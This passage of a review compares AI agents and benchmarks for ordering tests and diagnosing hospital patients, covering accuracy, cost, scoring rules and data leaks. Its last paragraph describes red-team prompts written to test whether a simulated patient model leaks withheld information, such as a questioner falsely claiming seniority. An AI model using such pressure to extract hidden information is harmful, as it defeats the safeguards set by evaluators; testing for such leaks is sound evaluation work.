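From the history alone, the model assigned pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.05 and cholecystitis 0.89, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The history listed cholecystitis as the reason for its removal, which probably misled the model. The probability of pulmonary embolism was 0.45 after an abdominal CT and rose to 0.96 after a chest CT. The agent reached the correct diagnosis in all five runs.

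The program chose the chest CT using a different set of probabilities from these, which the researchers asked for separately. These probabilities make the scan look like a sensible order, and they show that the model had already assigned a fairly high probability to a clot before the scan. A reviewer still has to infer that this was the reason for the order.

The researchers also picked the example from cases where the wrong disease ranked first at the start and the right one ranked first at the end. They favoured large changes, so the example is more dramatic than most work-ups. Across all patients, the model's coded diagnosis was correct in 59.3% of runs on the history alone and in 86.5% after the tests.

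### Accuracy on 546 admissions

The test set has 437 admissions from MIRA-v2 and 109 for one of five other diseases: bowel obstruction, heart failure, heart attack, meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Bao and colleagues left out patients whose history disclosed the diagnosis, and only 15 of MIRA-v2's 90 pulmonary embolism cases remained. The four abdominal diseases make up 70% of the total.

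The researchers compared Decision2Care with Zhang and colleagues' agent running on three language models. Each system worked up every patient five times. The table gives the average percentage of correct diagnoses, with the number of patients in brackets.

| | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 diseases (546) | 86.5 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| Appendicitis (148) | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
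| Cholecystitis (129) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 91.0 |
| Diverticulitis (54) | 88.1 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| Pancreatitis (52) | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| Median time per work-up | 2.2 s | 92.7 s | 92.4 s | 100.1 s |
| Cost per work-up | $0.002 | $0.04 | $0.13 | $0.15 |

Decision2Care was about as accurate as the agent using GPT-OSS-120B. It was less accurate than the agent using either of the other two models, and those differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But it was faster and cost less than the agent.

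Decision2Care read the patient's history in the hospital's own text, while the other agent got it by questioning MIRA's simulated patient, which is meant to withhold events in the emergency department. The hospital's text described such events for 164 of the 546 patients. This probably mattered little. With the diseases weighted as in the MIRA physician comparison, Decision2Care scored 84.6% both on the MIRA-v2 patients and on those whose history contained no such events.

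Bao and colleagues also found that MIRA's published software returns radiology reports without masking the name of the patient's disease. They masked the disease names and reran the language-model agents for this comparison, so these scores are more trustworthy than scores from the software as published.

Replacing Jev made little difference overall. With the same questions and rules, another decision model reached 85.9%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model, reached 87.2% when the researchers read off the probability it gave each answer. Question design therefore seems to matter more than Jev's special training.

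### Gallstones without the inflammation

Decision2Care trails GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and cholecystitis cases account for more than half of the gap. Over five runs, the agent gave 144 wrong answers for these patients, of which 103 were codes for gallstones without cholecystitis. Most of these codes belong to the same category as the correct one and differ from it only in whether the gallbladder is inflamed. Meditron made the same mistake in 2024.

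The distinction isn't easy for doctors either. The board-certified physicians in the MIRA study diagnosed 80% of their cholecystitis patients correctly. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 87.8% with the same questions as Jev, so the error can be avoided even with the fixed format.

A wrong code also affects treatment. Decision2Care ordered antibiotics for 97.8% of the cholecystitis patients whom every system diagnosed correctly, but for 80.6% of all 129, including those misdiagnosed.

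### Which tests the agent obtained

Decision2Care began with the physical examination in 95% of runs. In 11 of the 12 diseases, its most common path then led to the test on which a guideline bases the diagnosis, such as ultrasound for cholecystitis. It obtained a guideline test in 71% to 99% of runs for nine of these 11 diseases, 52% for heart attack, and 49% for heart failure. For pneumonia, the twelfth disease, it obtained one in 79% of runs.

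The heart attack result is the more worrying of the two. The key blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Bao and colleagues had excluded heart attack patients without a troponin measurement, so one should have been on file for everyone in the group, yet the agent finished nearly half of its runs without it. The group had only 13 patients, so the exact rate is uncertain.

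The pancreatitis cases also show that an agent can diagnose accurately while skipping a test. In the run that the researchers analysed in detail, 37 of the 52 patients had a lipase or amylase result in the final file, and 15 had neither. The agent misdiagnosed four of the 52, so it must have diagnosed at least 11 of these 15 correctly without either result. Some of these diagnoses may have been based on a scan, but the others were premature.

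The next table compares the agents' requests with recorded care. Coverage is the percentage of recorded tests that the agent requested. Distance is the Tversky measure from the MIRA study, which also penalises extra tests (lower is better).

| | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 96.4% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Blood tests, coverage | 49.7% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 43.9% |
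| Blood tests, distance | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Imaging, coverage | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| Imaging, distance | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Microbiology, coverage | 12.8% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

Decision2Care requested more of the recorded blood tests than the language-model agents did, but its distance was the worst, so it must have ordered many tests that the hospital didn't. This is likely when each test gets its own yes/no question, because any number of tests can reach 0.5. The share of recorded blood tests it requested also varied widely around the average, with 16.6% in appendicitis and 79.7% in pneumonia.

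Doctors reviewed the agent's choice of information only in another task, where it selected records to predict a patient's risk of death. The three intensive care clinicians found no essential record missing in 91% of 216 reviews, but an unnecessary step in 56%.

### Which results the diagnosis depended on

Each question takes a fraction of a second, so Bao and colleagues could remove one kind of result from every completed file and ask for the diagnosis again. The table covers only the patients who had that kind of result.

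| Removed from the file | Patients | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase, all diseases | 152 | −9.9 points |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

The loss in pancreatitis amounts to about 20 of the 37 patients. Removing routine blood tests, vital signs or the physical examination changed overall accuracy by 1.3 points or less, so the agent's diagnoses hardly depended on the examination findings. The agent still performed the examination almost every time, as guidelines recommend, and a score for guideline adherence gives full credit for this.

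The experiment shows which results supported the final diagnosis, but not what the agent would have ordered without one of them, because the researchers didn't repeat the work-up after removing a result.

Decision2Care also tested 14 changes to the order of the options, the wording of the questions and the format of the file. Accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.3 points. The only change with a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing was showing laboratory results as bare numbers, without reference ranges or labels for abnormal values, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the ranges but keeping the labels lowered it by 0.2 points.

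Decision2Care normally receives those labels, so the program compares results with their reference ranges, a step the Llama 2 models often got wrong. None of the 14 versions supplied the ranges without the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether Jev can make the comparison itself.

These are also averages over 12 diseases, so gains in one can cancel losses in another. Hager and colleagues found their largest order effect in a single disease. The small changes are good evidence that the agent's overall accuracy is stable, but weaker evidence that each patient's diagnosis is stable.

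### Four confident errors

After each work-up, the model gives the probability that its diagnosis is correct. Bao and colleagues set a threshold of 0.70 so that the agent would keep about half of its diagnoses and send the rest to a clinician. In the run they analysed, it kept 269, of which 265 were correct. This single probability separated correct from incorrect diagnoses about as well as agreement among five runs of the language-model agents.

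Appendicitis made the task easier. It accounted for 130 of the 269 accepted patients, and all 130 were diagnosed correctly. Among the other 139 patients, four diagnoses (about 3%) were wrong.

All four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each case, the model's confidence rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when it received a single imaging report.

- The agent diagnosed a patient with gallstone pancreatitis as having cholecystitis. It had never ordered lipase or amylase, and the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis".
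- It coded one case of cholecystitis as gallstones alone.
- It coded another as a blocked bile duct.
- It diagnosed a third patient with cholecystitis as having blood in the abdomen. The CT dated from the day after the gallbladder operation and showed bleeding from the surgery.

When the researchers removed that report, the model gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases. The exception was the patient with pancreatitis, whose case closely resembles the invented example of a skipped lipase test. For this patient, the researchers supplied the missing result, which Hager and colleagues had not done. The model's diagnosis was still wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the patient to a clinician. Ordering the test would therefore have prevented the confident error without correcting the diagnosis.

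In the case of the patient with bleeding after surgery, the agent was supposed to be working up a new arrival, but the environment wrongly gave it a scan from after the operation. The agent's answer described that scan reasonably well, but the reference diagnosis was the disease that had led to the surgery.

### Drug orders and who judged them

For treatment, the model answers yes/no questions about 42 categories of medicine and 100 groups of procedures. It then chooses specific drugs and doses, and further questions check them against the patient's allergies and kidney function. One patient with appendicitis had a listed allergy to cefaclor, an antibiotic. The checks rejected ceftriaxone and then cefazolin, two related drugs, before the model chose metronidazole with ciprofloxacin.

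Bao and colleagues scored the drug orders with the evaluator from the MIRA study but replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model judge. A physician had checked a sample of the GPT-4o version's decisions, but that check doesn't validate the decisions of a different model. The judge received every system's orders in the same format with no sign of their origin, which reduces the risk that it favoured a familiar style.

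The table shows the percentage of decisions that the judge accepted as adherent. It covers 355 patients across seven diseases, and every system had diagnosed all of them correctly. "Recorded care" means medicines from the first day and the emergency department.

| | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Recorded care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per patient | 88.2 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
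| Cholecystitis: intravenous fluids | 100 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 71.8 | 97.8 |
| Pancreatitis: intravenous fluids | 97.9 | 59.9 | 56.1 | 98.3 | 83.0 |
| Appendicitis: antibiotics | 97.2 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 88.6 | 66.0 |
| Pancreatitis: antibiotics | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 66.0 |
| Diverticulitis: pain relief | 28.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 36.7 |

Fluids in cholecystitis are the clearest case of a missing treatment. Doctors gave them to nearly every patient, but the agent running on GLM-5 ordered them for fewer than one in twenty. GLM-5 may well contain the knowledge that these patients need fluids, but it had to include them in a plan without a prompt, whereas Decision2Care was asked directly about every category. Much of the difference may therefore come from those direct questions.

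The lead over recorded care is less convincing. As in the MIRA study, the judge had no access to the patient's file, so its judgments couldn't account for any good reason a doctor had for giving antibiotics in pancreatitis. The standard may also be faulty in places, since the hospital met it for pain relief in only about a third of diverticulitis patients.

A checklist can also lead to too much treatment. Decision2Care ordered preventive blood thinners for 92.3% of the patients who received them on the first day, but also for 63% of those who didn't. Only 43% of its procedure requests matched a recorded procedure, compared with 55% to 58% for the language-model agents. The adherence score mostly penalises omissions, so it doesn't reflect these extra orders.

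### What a fixed menu prevents and what it conceals

A fixed menu rules out several failures from the earlier studies. The model can't invent a tool, because the program offers only real ones, and it can't break the reply format, because the model writes no text. It also can't overlook a listed test once the program prompts it about that test. But the program prompts it only about the groups it reaches, and a test on the menu can still go unordered, as happened with the pancreatitis patients who had no enzyme results.

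A menu can also leave out the right option. Because a Choice has to divide a total probability of 1 among the options it has, a wrong one can then look convincing. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 decision models on general tasks by reordering the options and by removing the correct one. The most accurate model ranked only seventh in reliability, and a slightly newer version of Jev than the one in Decision2Care was among the two most reliable. Decision2Care reduces the risk of omitting the right diagnosis by using the whole catalogue of codes. However, its drug menus contain only combinations that appear in MIMIC-IV's first-day orders, so a suitable treatment that this hospital didn't use can't receive any probability.

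The probabilities can also look more precise than they are. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested Jev and three similar models on 86 medical tasks. On text tasks, the models' probabilities typically differed from their actual accuracy by only 5 to 7 points. But on emergency triage, which requires weighing several findings at once, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for nurses. Choosing tests is closer to triage than to looking up a fact in a report. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found no practical advantage in calibration over the general model GPT-6 Sol and recommends validating the probabilities for each task before clinical use. Bao and colleagues tested whether higher confidence went with correct diagnoses, but acknowledge that a hospital would still need to check the probabilities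 on its own patients.

Even accurate probabilities wouldn't make 0.5 the right threshold for every test. If *p* is the probability that a patient needs a test, ordering it makes sense when

*p > harm of a needless test ÷ (harm of a needless test + harm of a missed one)*

If missing a needed lipase test is nine times as harmful as ordering a needless one, the threshold for ordering it should be 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. A CT scan would need a higher threshold because it exposes the patient to radiation. Bao and colleagues varied the threshold only for procedures. When they raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of the agent's requests that matched the record rose from 43% to 58%, but the share of recorded procedures that the agent requested fell from 62% to 30%. The saved probabilities could be used to repeat this analysis for blood tests and count how many of the missing lipase orders a lower threshold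 would have recovered.

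## Beyond abdominal pain: recorded orders, raw databases and test costs

A short standard set of tests covers the four abdominal diseases, but patients across the hospital need a much wider range. In *CLIBENCH*, Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024) sampled MIMIC-IV admissions from across the hospital's 21 services and asked models to predict what the clinicians had ordered.

### Predicting the first batch of orders

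CliBench has four tasks (diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and prescriptions), each with about 1,000 admissions. For laboratory tests, the model receives the patient's details and the notes available at admission, including the history and physical examination. It lists the tests it would order first but never sees their results. Ma and colleagues score only this first batch because clinicians chose later tests based on earlier results, and the record contains results only for the tests they ordered.

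Each recorded test has a code in LOINC, a standard catalogue of laboratory measurements. A model can answer in codes or in words. If it uses words, a program compares their meaning with the definition of every code and picks the closest. The score for the two lists is

*F1 = 2 × shared ÷ (predicted + recorded)*

"Shared" is the number of tests on both lists. Ma and colleagues add up the counts from all admissions before calculating the score. They also repeat the calculation with broader groups of tests, so a model gets some credit for choosing a related test. Nearly all the models score above 99% at the broadest level, so it hardly distinguishes them. The table shows F1 in per cent at the other three levels.

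| Model | Broad group | Narrower group | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 48.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 75.7 | 48.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 77.5 | 49.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 77.2 | 49.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | 77.2 | 48.4 | 21.8 |

The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest on exact tests. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 scored 11.8 points higher than the 8-billion version on exact diagnoses and 5.6 points higher on prescriptions, but 3.7 points lower on laboratory tests. Ma and colleagues suggest that models are less familiar with laboratory orders because diseases and medicines probably appear more often in the training data.

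The scoring could also explain this odd ranking. An average admission in the test set has 47 recorded tests in its first batch. A model that names ten tests, all of them in that batch, scores only 2 × 10 ÷ (10 + 47) = 35%. Naming a panel such as "complete blood count" lowers the score further, because the program matches it to only the closest code, while the record lists each value separately. A model can therefore raise its score by writing out every component, without showing better clinical judgement.

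The sample also makes the task harder than everyday ordering, because Ma and colleagues balanced it across categories of tests, and unusual tests therefore appear more often than in a random sample. The first batch averages 36 tests in the admissions they set aside for training. A low F1 means that a model failed to reproduce the hospital's list, which a doctor from another hospital might also fail to do.

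### Searching a year of records

CliBench tested models from 2024. *AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models similar prediction tasks but no prepared notes. The model receives a patient identifier, a time and an instruction, and has to search a database of everything on file up to that time. The six tasks are to predict diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures and the hospital unit the patient will move to next.

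The researchers set the time to one minute before the event the agent has to predict and remove all later entries. In the main set of laboratory cases, a patient's database holds an average of 850 records from about 18 tables, covering nearly a year. The correct answer contains 30 tests on average, out of 1,170 the agent could name.

The agent has 19 tools. Some retrieve records by date, keyword or value, or query the database in SQL. Others list the tables and their columns, search medical literature, or match a term to the list of valid answers. The agent can take up to 100 turns.

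The table shows F1 scores as percentages for two of the tasks. ReAct is the prompting method used in the LA-CDM comparison. Liao and colleagues' method, RetroSum, has the model reread the whole exchange every ten turns and add a new summary to it. In the version shown, the agent also retrieves advice that it wrote after earlier cases, much as DxEvolve does.

| Model | Laboratory tests, ReAct | Laboratory tests, RetroSum | Diagnoses, ReAct | Diagnoses, RetroSum |
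|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.5 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 18.6 | 23.2 | 38.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.0 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 25.1 |

GPT-5-mini's 29.9% is higher than any CliBench score for exact tests, but this doesn't show progress because the patients and the list of valid answers differ. The best agent's list still differed from the hospital's on far more tests than it matched.

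Replacing the original results with summaries can make a model perform worse. ReSum, an older method that does this, cut Grok-4.1-fast's score on laboratory tests from 18.6% to 8.8%. Liao and colleagues think this is because the summaries drop early results, which often look irrelevant until a later result shows why they matter. Their own method keeps the full exchange, which requires a much longer context than the Llama 2 models had.

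### A result not found and a test not ordered

In MIMIC-CDM, a model orders a test and receives the result in one step. In AgentEHR, the agent uses its tools to find results of tests the hospital has already performed, and separately submits its orders as a list at the end.

If a patient's lipase was measured the evening before the agent starts work and the agent never opens the laboratory table, it has failed to find a result. If no lipase is on file, the clinicians order one a minute after the agent starts, and the agent's list omits it, the agent has failed to order a test. The agent can also choose the right test but submit the wrong name for it. The second and third failures affect the F1 score in the same way, while the first affects it only if it changes the agent's list.

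Liao and colleagues analysed errors only for the diagnosis task, in which the agent starts about two minutes before discharge, when nearly every result is on file and nothing remains to be ordered. Failed runs mostly contained repeated actions and errors labelled "No Candidate Tool". The candidate tools match a term to the list of valid answers, so this label probably refers to runs that went wrong at that step. Agents using ReSum often searched for all 100 turns, while most runs with RetroSum took 20 to 40.

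These are failures in searching and using the tools, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent knows which test a patient needs. To examine that, a researcher could check the log to see whether the agent had seen the results that gave the clinicians a reason to order each test missing from its list. If it had, the agent chose its tests poorly.

The laboratory task also needs a comparison between the agents and a program that simply repeats the previous batch of tests. Hospital patients often have the same blood tests every morning, so such a program might score quite well. The comparison would show how much of the agents' score reflects hospital routine.

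### Putting a price on each request

F1 gives a sodium measurement the same weight as any other test, whatever it costs or contributes. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) instead charged for every request. *Science* published a later version in October 2026. The 2025 version uses 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and no hospital database.

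A physician or model starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and answers each request. The costs add up as follows:

1. Questions about the history and physical examination cost $300 per visit. Any number of consecutive questions counts as one visit, which ends when the doctor or model orders a test.
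2. For each test, a language model translates the request into one or more CPT codes, which American hospitals use for billing.
3. A program looks up the codes in a price list that a large American health system published in 2023.
4. If no code fits, which happened for fewer than 2% of tests, a language model estimates the price.

Nori and colleagues also use price as a rough substitute for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, and don't present the totals as real bills. But some of the incentives are strange. A model that asks questions, orders a blood test and then asks one more question is charged for two visits, or $600, while a doctor in an emergency department can walk back to the bedside without charging the patient again.

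The table shows the results for the teaching cases in the 2025 version. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system, here running on OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and the second proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks that the panel's work is consistent and its test names are valid.

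The comparison with o3 alone is the most useful for test ordering because the underlying model is the same. The panel reached about the same accuracy for less than a third of the cost. So o3 could solve these cases with cheaper work-ups, but it didn't do so when prompted simply to ask enough questions and order enough tests. The most accurate setting raised accuracy by another 5.6 points and tripled the cost.

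The model judge that graded the diagnoses was also o3, so it may have favoured answers from its own system. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought it had been too strict on four of these.

### Inventing results for tests that nobody performed

At first, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a test wasn't in the published case. Physicians and models often requested such tests in trial runs. Nori and colleagues found that the reply revealed when a request was on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable work-ups that differed from the original doctors'. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, with no sign that it was invented.

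MIMIC-CDM and MIRA return no result for such a test. An invented result also lets the study charge for an unnecessary test, as a hospital would. But the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis when it invents the result, so a result that fits the diagnosis too neatly could be a clue.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided after discussion that none had disclosed the diagnosis. This suggests that obvious leaks are not a problem, but it doesn't establish that the invented values resemble what the patient's blood tests would have shown. Nori and colleagues could test that by hiding some real results from the gatekeeper, asking it to invent replacements, and comparing the two.

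### Teaching cases and hospital encounters

The *Science* version adds 325 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department part of the Boston records, all of whom the hospital later admitted. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for physicians. On the 304 teaching cases, it scored 83.2% and physicians scored 36.1%.

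The Cyprus Mail headline *Microsoft AI tool twice as accurate as doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) is therefore right about the teaching cases. On the hospital encounters, MAI-DxO was about 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors, which is still a large gap. These encounters are a better guide to ordinary work, because journals choose teaching cases for their difficulty.

Access to reference material explains some of the change in the physicians' score since 2025. A Romanian account, *Microsoft prezintă un sistem AI pentru diagnostic medical*, puts their accuracy on the teaching cases at about 22% without textbooks and online resources and 36% with them. The later comparison is fairer because doctors can look things up at work.

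According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft estimates that MAI-DxO's tests cost one-third to one-half as much as the physicians'. This range doesn't separate the hospital encounters from the teaching cases. The saving is much larger than the 20% in the 2025 version, but it can't all be credited to a better system because the physicians' working conditions also changed. The 2025 version's dollar amounts and its rule about invented results apply only to the teaching cases.

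Cyprus Mail reports that Microsoft plans to test the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess, where it will help decide which patients in the emergency waiting room need care most urgently. The MIMIC-IV data come from the same hospital, so this trial won't show whether the results carry over to other hospitals.

### One patient and three sets of orders

The invented patient with gallstones and a high lipase shows how a score for matching the record and a score for cost can conflict. Suppose the hospital ordered eight blood tests, including lipase, at $10 each and an ultrasound at $200, for a total of nine orders and $280. The prices are invented, and the table leaves out the $300 visit, which is the same for everyone.

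| Model | Orders | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All nine, plus a CT scan at $1,000 | 2 × 9 ÷ (10 + 9) = 0.95 | $1,280 |
| B | Lipase, white cell count and ultrasound | 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 0.50 | $220 |
| C | All except lipase | 2 × 8 ÷ (8 + 9) = 0.94 | $270 |

Model A matches the record best even though its tests cost more than four times as much as the hospital's, because F1 counts the CT scan as just one extra item. Model B matches poorly but has the lipase result and a gallbladder scan, the evidence that matters most for this patient. The overlap measure in the MIRA study scores imaging separately, so it would reveal A's extra scan, but it doesn't include prices either.

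Model C does well on both F1 and cost, but it leaves out lipase, the one test whose result would point to pancreatitis. The omission lowers its F1 by only 0.06 and saves $10, so it is hard to notice from either score.

### Patients who need no tests

CliBench leaves out admissions with no recorded laboratory orders, and AgentEHR tests laboratory ordering only at points where clinicians ordered something. The emergency patients in the *Science* study were all ill enough to be admitted. So none of the three can show whether a model would order no tests when none are needed.

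*Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that included many such patients. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each system for a plan. At 2026 Medicare rates, the tests and referrals in these plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans.

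In two-thirds of the visits, the physician had ordered no tests. All 24 systems recommended testing in those visits, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were no less likely to recommend tests than general chatbots. Telling the models to consider costs reduced the difference from physicians but did not eliminate it.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with MAI-DxO's savings, because the tasks are very different. MAI-DxO could order a few tests, read the results and stop, and one member of its panel was assigned to object to waste. The 24 systems had to write a complete plan at once, which encourages a model to list every test that might be useful. The physicians' plans aren't a perfect standard, and the price difference alone doesn't show whether any of the extra tests would have found a disease the physician missed.

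## What the cases share, and why their scores cannot be compared directly

The main environments all start from a patient's hospital record and log what a model requests, but they differ in almost every detail that affects a score. In the table, an unrecorded test is one the hospital never performed on that patient.

| Environment | Cases | Diseases | What the model sees first | Reply to an unrecorded test | Standard for test orders | Who judges the answer |
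|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 | 4 | History of present illness | "NA" for a blood test; for a scan, a suggestion to try another type | Guideline checklist | A program that searches for accepted phrases |
| MIRA and MIRA-v2 | 574 and 551 | 8 and 7 | Main complaint, then a simulated patient | "N/A" or a short message | Recorded care (MIRA only) | A language model |
| Decision2Care | 546 | 12 | History and sex | For a scan, a message that it is unavailable | Guideline tests and recorded care | A program that uses MIMIC-CDM's rule |
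| CliBench | About 1,000 per task | Hospital-wide | Notes available at admission | None, since the model sees no results | Recorded first batch | A program that compares codes |
| AgentEHR | Six prediction tasks | Hospital-wide | Patient identifier, time and instruction | None, since the agent only submits a list | Recorded orders | A program that compares lists |
| Nori and colleagues' teaching cases | 304 | Wide range | Summary of two or three sentences | An invented result | None, only a price | A language model |

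The information an agent starts with greatly affects its accuracy. When Bao and colleagues withheld the history from Decision2Care, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, although it could still request every test. An agent that receives a written history therefore has an easier task than one that starts with a complaint and has to ask the right questions.

The marking rules differ too. MIRA's judge accepts "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" as a diagnosis of cholecystitis, but MIMIC-CDM's program would probably reject it because it names the bile duct stone first. Qiu and colleagues reused 599 of the MIMIC-CDM patients but applied a third rule, comparing answers with the full coded diagnosis.

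How much this matters depends on the form of the answer. In one run, Bao and colleagues' model judge agreed with the MIMIC-CDM rule on all 546 of Decision2Care's diagnoses, but those diagnoses were titles from a catalogue of codes, which left little to interpret. On published cases from many specialties, a second model agreed with Qiu and colleagues' judge only 86% to 90% of the time.

### When the hospital never did the test

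Refusals are common. Over five runs, the records contained reports for 72% of the CT scans that Decision2Care requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRI scans.

A refusal can also be informative. In the supplement to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, MIRA orders blood tests for a patient with pneumonia, including D-dimer, which helps doctors rule out a blood clot in the lungs. The request was reasonable for someone with a cough and shortness of breath, but MIRA receives "N/A" for D-dimer. That reply suggests that the patient's own doctors weren't very worried about a clot, which makes pneumonia more likely.

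Some invented numbers show how strong such a hint could be. Suppose the hospital measured D-dimer in 60% of patients with a clot and 10% of patients with pneumonia. A refusal then occurs in 40% of the first group and 90% of the second, so

*odds of a clot after a refusal = odds before × (0.40 ÷ 0.90) = odds before × 0.44*

The odds fall by more than half even though the model has received no information about the patient's blood. Researchers could measure the real effect by giving a model only the list of tests on file, without the results, and asking for a diagnosis. If it did better than a model given only the history, the list itself would be a clue to the diagnosis.

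The sensible request also earns nothing, since a comparison with recorded care counts it as an extra test.

Hager and colleagues argue in their defence that the record should contain enough for a diagnosis, which addresses the worry that a case might be unsolvable but not the worry about hints. Ferber and colleagues, who built MIRA, point out that their physicians worked under the same constraints as the agent.

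The shared constraint makes the comparison between MIRA and the physicians fairer, but not completely fair. MIRA requested far more blood tests, so it probably also received more refusals and had more hints. The comparison also doesn't correct MIRA's accuracy figure when it is quoted alone, as most people will quote it.

Nori and colleagues' invented results avoid such hints, but they may be wrong, so neither solution is clearly better.

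### Patients who passed the filters

MIMIC-CDM includes only patients with a physical examination, laboratory results and at least one abdominal scan on file. Hager and colleagues required the examination because the guidelines treat it as crucial, and they required the laboratory results and scan to improve data quality.

These filters suit a test of diagnosis, but they weaken a test of ordering by removing the patients for whom the right decision was to order less. For example, the dataset excludes any young patient with suspected appendicitis whom the Boston surgeons operated on without first ordering a scan, which Di Saverio and colleagues' guideline sometimes allows.

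Ferber and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale in the MIRA study, removing a few admissions that lacked the core evidence, for example because another hospital had done the decisive scan. They argue that such cases would be unfair to the agent and the physicians, and they are right when the task is scoring a diagnosis. But an agent in a real emergency department will meet patients whose decisive scan is at another hospital, and should ask for that scan before ordering a new one.

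Hager and colleagues also excluded anyone with more than one of their four diseases. Gallstones can cause pancreatitis and inflame the gallbladder in the same patient, and a doctor who stops testing after a high lipase suggests pancreatitis would miss the inflamed gallbladder. No patient in MIMIC-CDM has both diagnoses, so a model that stops at the first convincing result can't miss a second diagnosis in this way.

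Hager and colleagues acknowledge that their four diseases cover far less than the full range of abdominal illness, and they call for evaluating models on more diagnoses and other complaints. Later teams have added diseases, but their main datasets still can't show whether an agent would avoid unnecessary care for a healthy person, because the hospital admitted every patient in them.

### Histories that disclose the diagnosis

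A diagnosis leak is hardest to avoid when patients arrive already diagnosed. Bao and colleagues started with a larger pool of 873 admissions and applied MIMIC-CDM's rule against histories that disclose the diagnosis. They excluded 325 admissions under this rule and lost two more for technical reasons, which left 546.

The losses were very uneven.

| Disease | Patients in MIRA-v2 | Patients left in the Decision2Care study |
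|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis | 383 | 383 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 90 | 15 |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 | 18 |
| Pneumonia | 29 | 21 |
| Total | 551 | 437 |

The filter kept 109 of the 322 admissions that Bao and colleagues had collected for their five additional diseases. It removed five out of six patients with pulmonary embolism. All the abdominal patients remained, which suggests that they had already been through a similar filter.

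This doesn't mean that MIRA received the answer for 75 patients with a clot, because it questions a simulated patient instead of reading the history. Ferber and colleagues' leak audit found no conversation in which the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis too early.

Ferber and colleagues also wrote eleven prompts to test whether the patient model would reveal information it was supposed to withhold. In one, the questioner claims to be the head of department. Another asks for every possible disease in a rhyme. A diagnostic agent is unlikely to try such attacks. The more ordinary risk is that the patient model truthfully repeats what a doctor at another hospital said, and the instruction to withhold events from the current stay doesn't clearly cover that.

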